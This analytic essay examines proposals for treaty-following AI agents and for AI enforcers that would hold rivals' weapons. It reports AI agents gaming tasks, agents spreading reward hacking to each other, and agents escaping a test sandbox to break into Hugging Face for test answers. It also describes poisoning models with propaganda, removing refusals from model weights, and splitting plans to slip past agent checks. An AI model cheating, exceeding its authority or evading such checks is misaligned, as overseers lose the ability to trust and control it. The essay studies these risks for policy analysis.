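A government can sign a fair settlement and still break it. Two proposals would use AI to make that harder. States could design their own AI agents to refuse orders that would breach a treaty. More radically, rivals could give control of their weapons to an AI they both trust and let it punish whichever side cheats.

### Agents that refuse an order

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) adapts an earlier proposal for AI agents that obey domestic law. The agents would carry out their state's instructions unless doing so would breach a treaty the state has designated.

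The proposal responds to a danger in agents that are loyal only to their government. Such an agent would not refuse an illegal order, tell a newspaper about it or worry about prosecution, as a soldier might. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which people behaved less honestly when they delegated tasks to AI, and in which machines went along with requests to cheat far more often than human helpers did. Purely loyal agents would also hurt a government that meant to keep its word, because if one broke the treaty on its own initiative, rivals would probably assume that it had secret orders.

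Before acting, a treaty-following agent would go through something like these steps:

1. It looks for possible breaches in its goal and in its plan.
2. It finds the relevant provisions and compares plausible readings of them.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of a tribunal named in the treaty.
4. It estimates how likely a breach is, and compares the result with the legal risk that the treaty allows.
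5. It goes ahead, or it refuses and looks for a lawful alternative.

Agents could reuse earlier conclusions and fully analyze only doubtful cases, since fully analyzing every small action would take a lot of time and computing power.

### Who decides what the treaty means

By default, the agents would apply the rules of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under these rules, an interpreter must read a treaty in good faith, give its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and consider how the parties have applied it since signing.

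AI systems already do some of this well. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written briefs in the Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law, and the briefs earned average to superior scores. The judges praised their clarity but found the legal analysis weaker. A more serious worry is that a model's stated reasoning may differ from what produced its answer. When the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis questioned models about customary international law, the answers described the correct method, but the models had searched the general literature, including reports by non-profit groups, instead of looking at what states do.

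A government could also try to corrupt the evidence. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, has published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. A party to a treaty could similarly publish large numbers of false accounts online of how states had applied it. The agents could guard against this by relying only on records that all parties had authenticated.

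Maas and Olasunkanmi also suggest that states write special rules of interpretation and appoint a tribunal of human judges, which could rule on hypothetical cases before real ones arose. But governments would probably want their agents, like their lawyers now, to choose the most favourable reading they can defend. Each side's agents would then interpret the treaty slightly differently. That might be tolerable in a customs agreement, but a small difference over what counts as preparing an attack could start a war.

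If an agent broke the treaty anyway, it might be unclear whether its state was legally responsible. The usual reference, a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, holds states responsible for the acts of their own organs and of others under their instructions or control. But the official commentary says that an act of a state must involve some action or omission by a human being. Maas and Olasunkanmi think existing law can cover AI agents, since people deploy and instruct them, but they advise states to say so in the treaty. Otherwise a clever agent might conclude that the treaty binds only states. They oppose giving agents international legal personality because it would let a state distance itself from what its agents did.

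### Three ways around the treaty

A state could replace its treaty-following agents with obedient ones. Inspectors could guard against this by comparing the models in its data centres with the approved version, or by requiring every agent to connect to a certified server that randomly audited the agent's legal judgements. They could also look for hidden data centres, which Maas and Olasunkanmi think would be hard to conceal at scale. But a government can comply for years and load a different model on the day it attacks. Research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* shows that anyone with a model's trained parameters can cheaply remove its refusals.

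Treaty-following agents therefore delay a violation more than they penalize it. In the five-period example, suppose switching models disrupted side A's army and cut its chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.7. A's gain from breaking the deal would fall from 1.5 to 1.1, so a guarantor would still have to deter A.

The state could also use people to break the treaty. Armies can still plan and carry out an offensive without AI agents, so a refusal would hinder them little. The commitment would become stronger as armies forgot how to fight without AI. But a government that depended on its agents that much would be in serious trouble if they misread the treaty and refused to fight while the country was under attack. The Pentagon might accept limits it had negotiated itself more easily than Anthropic's, but its commanders would face the same risk of a refusal in battle.

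Exploiting an ambiguity would be the hardest method to catch. Suppose the treaty requires agents to refuse any task with more than a 10% chance of being a breach, and a general divides a plan into ten tasks that each have an 8% chance. Ten agents would each accept a task, although the chance of at least one breach would be 57% if the risks were independent. Maas and Olasunkanmi recognise a version of this problem, in which every agent considers its own part legal and attributes the illegal result to the others. A government could also test different wordings on its own copy of the model until it found one that the model accepted.

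The proposal would therefore be most useful to governments that want to keep a treaty. It could stop a reckless official or an overzealous agent from causing an incident, and it would make an honest government easier to believe. It would offer much less protection against leaders who have decided to break the treaty and have time to prepare.

### Handing over the weapons

The more radical proposal is aimed at exactly those leaders. Its supporters want to end what political scientists call the Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed a war on Sparta's fear of the growing power of Athens. Their argument has five premises:

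1. Rivals almost always have some deal that both would prefer to war. Even if their goals are incompatible, they could draw lots, with odds that reflected their strength. The exception is a side that values the other's losses for their own sake.
2. They fail to make the deal because nobody can verify their secrets and punish whoever breaks a promise. Within a country, the state punishes people who break contracts.
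3. An AI that controlled weapons could do this job between countries, because it could follow fixed rules indefinitely. No human institution can guarantee that.
4. Advanced AI systems could work out the details of such a deal and check the enforcer well enough.
5. Leaders would trust the AI enough to give it control of their weapons.

If all five hold, rivals would settle, and they would tend to settle permanently, since each would rather remove the military threat for good than face a later challenge. Even small early agreements could quickly grow into a comprehensive one.

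The first premise is close to Fearon's result and fails in the same case, when leaders gain from a war that harms their country.

Supporters of the second premise point out that governments have created enforcers over themselves before, as when the American states federated and European countries gave up some sovereignty to the EU. But neither case involved enemies handing over their weapons. The American states had just won a war as allies, and their union still broke down into civil war in 1861. The EU has no army, and Britain was able to leave.

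On the fourth premise, supporters concede that inspecting a model does not tell you how it will behave, and that someone could sabotage even a jointly trained one. They reply that verification only has to be adequate, not perfect. They argue that advanced AI systems could inspect each other, train a successor together and keep its parameters in joint custody, none of which human institutions can do with people. They add that large-scale cheating is hard to hide.

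They expect trust to develop gradually. By the time such a deal was possible, AI systems would already run much of the army and the economy, and the systems a leader relied on every day would recommend the deal. The enforcer would also only have to be better than the alternative, which might be a war or falling hopelessly behind within months.

How much doubt a government should accept depends heavily on that alternative. Suppose two equal rivals dispute something worth 1, and a war would do 0.1 of damage to each, making it worth 0.4 to each. An enforced equal split is worth 0.5 if the AI is faithful and nothing if it secretly serves the other side. Handing over the weapons is better than war if the AI is more than 80% likely to be faithful. If war would do 0.4 of damage to each side, a chance above 20% would be enough.

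So the worse the war a leader fears, the less trustworthy an enforcer needs to be before the leader should accept it. That explains how such a deal could happen, but it gives little assurance that the result would be good. War may also be the wrong comparison, because nuclear-armed rivals have mostly lived in a tense and expensive peace. If such a peace were worth 0.45 to each side, the enforcer would have to be at least 90% likely to be faithful.

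### Before the enforcer exists

Supporters admit that rapid progress in AI makes commitment problems worse, because power can shift further before anyone has built the enforcer. They add that higher stakes put more pressure on rivals to negotiate. Critics reply that the same pressure could lead a government to attack. If it expected its rival to gain a decisive lead in two years, and a joint enforcer would take three years to build and test, the enforcer would come too late to protect it.

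The leading side might not want the enforcer either, because it could drag out the talks for two years and then dictate terms. Its rival would know this, so even sincere negotiations could look like a trick to buy time.

Transferring the weapons would be as dangerous as disarming after a civil war, because the AI could not stop an attack until it controlled enough weapons. The sides could start by giving it those stationed near their common border. But before the AI became stronger than either side, whichever side expected to do badly under its rules would have a last chance to fight.

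### How reliable are today's agents?

An enforcer would have to do tedious work honestly for years, even when a false report was the easiest way to finish a task. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, with average rates for 20 models over 25 scenarios. The figures below for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Agents Cheat Far Less Than Competitors* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same results.

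| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The best model's cheating rate is low, but an enforcer would do many tasks. If it carried out 1,000 inspections a month, it would falsify eight of them at a cheating rate of 0.8%, and 41 at a rate of 4.1%. One false report that a missile depot was still locked could destroy a settlement.

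A second agent could check the first. If each cheated independently on 0.8% of tasks, both would cheat on only about one task in 16,000. But agents that see each other's work are not independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

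Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An enforcer made up of many agents would therefore need to limit what they saw of each other's work, which would make it harder for them to combine reports from different parts of a front.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. An AI enforcing a treaty would above all have to stay within its authority, and these agents exceeded theirs to get a better score.

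These tests show that developers cannot yet make agents follow the purpose of a task every time, and a treaty enforcer would have to be much more reliable than the agents tested. None of the tests involved weapons or a government trying to corrupt the agents, and they do not show that an AI enforcer would betray a treaty. Human guarantors also fail, as the UN did in Rwanda. But thousands of people in a human army can object to a disastrous order, while copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake everywhere at once.

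### Promising restraint instead

A country could also try to reassure its rivals without giving up its weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* compares ways for the United States to promise that it will not exploit a decisive lead in AI.

Two things make such a promise hard to believe. A consequence that seems serious today, such as a damaged reputation, may matter little to a country that has become far more powerful than everyone else. The country's intentions may also change. If each new administration had an 80% chance of being restrained, there would be only a 51% chance that three in a row were.

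A costly signal whose cost is incurred up front does not help much here. A government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would gain even more from avoiding a preventive war than a peaceful government would, so it would send the same signal and wait.

A better signal would harm the United States only if it broke its promise. It could place valuable assets in escrow, recover them if it behaved well and forfeit them if it attacked. The assets would have to be worth more to it than domination, and the arrangement would still need an enforcer who could keep them out of reach of the strongest country in the world.

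The proposals for AI systems resemble treaty-following AI. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model's specification, which describes how they want it to behave. This would be a useful sign of intent, but easy to reverse. A much more ambitious proposal is for each AI system to refuse to help build a successor that lacks the same restriction. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that nobody knows how to do this reliably, and that it would remove a safety measure, people's ability to change an AI system's goals if they need to correct a mistake. A treaty enforcer whose rules could never be changed would carry the same danger.

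American restraint has practical advantages over a joint enforcer, although it would do little to reassure rivals who were sure of American dominance. The United States could start now, without any rival's agreement, and combine several imperfect measures. Its promise of restraint might also need to last only until rivals caught up, so it would not have to fix the balance of power forever.

### A settlement that outlives its makers

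An AI enforcer is meant to make a settlement last, which would be a serious problem if the settlement was unjust. The terms would depend on how strong each side was when it signed. In 1945, the victors of the Second World War gave five countries permanent seats on the UN Security Council. India has since become the world's most populous country but still has no permanent seat, because any change to the UN Charter needs the approval of all five. Other countries can ignore the Council or build rival institutions, but they could not ignore an enforcer that held all the important weapons.

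Such an order would also bind people who had no part in making it. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not create obligations for a country without its consent. But if the two strongest powers gave their weapons to one AI, a smaller country would have to live with the AI's rules even without a legal obligation to do so, as would everyone born later.

The agreement might not serve the citizens of the countries that signed it. If the AI systems that negotiated it were loyal to particular leaders, those leaders could divide power between themselves and have the enforcer protect them from everyone else. Rulers have always needed soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders that an AI enforcer might follow. In August 1991, for example, Soviet troops did not carry out a planned assault on the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

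This could happen without a conspiracy. A peace treaty between two governments would naturally forbid each to overthrow the other. If an AI enforced that clause by protecting both governments from all armed threats, it could also protect a dictator from a popular uprising. Promises to respect sovereignty have the same weakness, because in practice they often protect whoever controls the state.

Unjust orders have usually ended because leaders die, their successors want different things, officials stop believing in the rules, or outsiders or rebels grow strong enough to overthrow those in power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do at least all the mental work humans can, could remove most of these causes. They say AGI could preserve detailed goals perfectly and run institutions that pursued them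 for at least millions of years, and possibly trillions.

Part of their case is that computers can store information very reliably. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of its rules and regularly corrects each one to match the majority. If each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of an error in a given line between checks, at least two copies will have an error in that line only about three times in a million checks. With five copies, a majority would have an error in that line about once in 100 million checks. The same methods can protect an AI model, so the enforcer need not degrade or change over time.

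Rules also need interpreting. Preserving a treaty's exact wording would not settle whether "attack" covers the use of a weapon invented 300 years later. The institution could handle such questions by storing its original AI systems and consulting fresh copies of them. If it also had overwhelming military power, no rebel or foreign army could remove it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that this would be technically feasible, not that it is likely. It requires AI that reliably pursues the goals people give it, and the cheating results suggest developers do not yet have that. Holden Karnofsky had earlier argued that this century could shape the very long-term future. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called lock-in one of the weakest points of that argument, partly because he had no in-depth technical report to support it. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail,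 but nobody can test a claim about a million years. A settlement could do harm in far less time, for example by keeping the heirs of two dictators in power for two centuries.

### Expiry dates, amendments and vetoes

The parties could give the settlement an end date. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. An end date gives people who dislike the terms a chance to bargain over renewal, but both sides also know when the protection may end. If the enforcer let them rearm in the final years, an arms race would begin while the treaty was still in force. If it forbade rearming until the last day, whichever side could rearm faster would gain a large advantage once the treaty expired. A weaker side that foresaw this might prefer to fight before signing.

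A right to withdraw creates much the same problem, except that one side chooses the date. A long notice period would give the other side time to prepare, but the enforcer would eventually have to return the weapons, and the side asking for them back would probably be the one that had grown stronger.

Amendment rules would let members change the order without ending it. But if a two-thirds vote could change the terms, a country would be safe only as long as its rivals and their friends had less than two-thirds of the votes. A rising power could win the missing votes by offering trade or threatening sanctions, and then change the settlement without using force.

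A tribunal could adapt the rules more gradually. Maas and Olasunkanmi see this as a way to avoid binding AI agents forever to the treaty's original text. They also warn that states might withdraw if the judges moved too far from what the states had agreed. The parties would fight over who became a judge. The United States, for example, blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019.

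A veto over amendments would reassure the weaker side, because nobody could change the terms without its consent. It would also let anyone who benefits from an unjust arrangement keep it, as the Security Council's permanent members can. A veto over the enforcer's actions would allow people to stop a dangerous mistake, but a government that had broken the treaty could use it to escape punishment.

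The same choice arises over who can turn the enforcer off. If either side could do so alone, the enforcer would restrain neither. If both had to agree, a side that benefited from a fault could refuse to shut the system down. An outside panel could control the switch instead, but the panel would then be the real guarantor, and each government would have a strong reason to bribe or threaten its members.

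The terms of the settlement could also change by formula. After the 1920 census, the US Congress failed to redistribute seats in the House of Representatives, partly because rural areas stood to lose them. A 1929 law made later redistributions largely automatic. An AI enforcer could similarly adjust each country's share of a disputed resource as populations changed, without waiting for the country whose share would shrink to agree.

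But a side that expects to shrink must still prefer the formula to fighting immediately. In the five-period example, the fixed split is worth only 0.1 more to B than war, so the formula could reduce B's total over the five periods by at most 0.1. B would accept larger changes if war were more destructive, but there is almost no room to make the settlement flexible when the temptation to fight is strongest.
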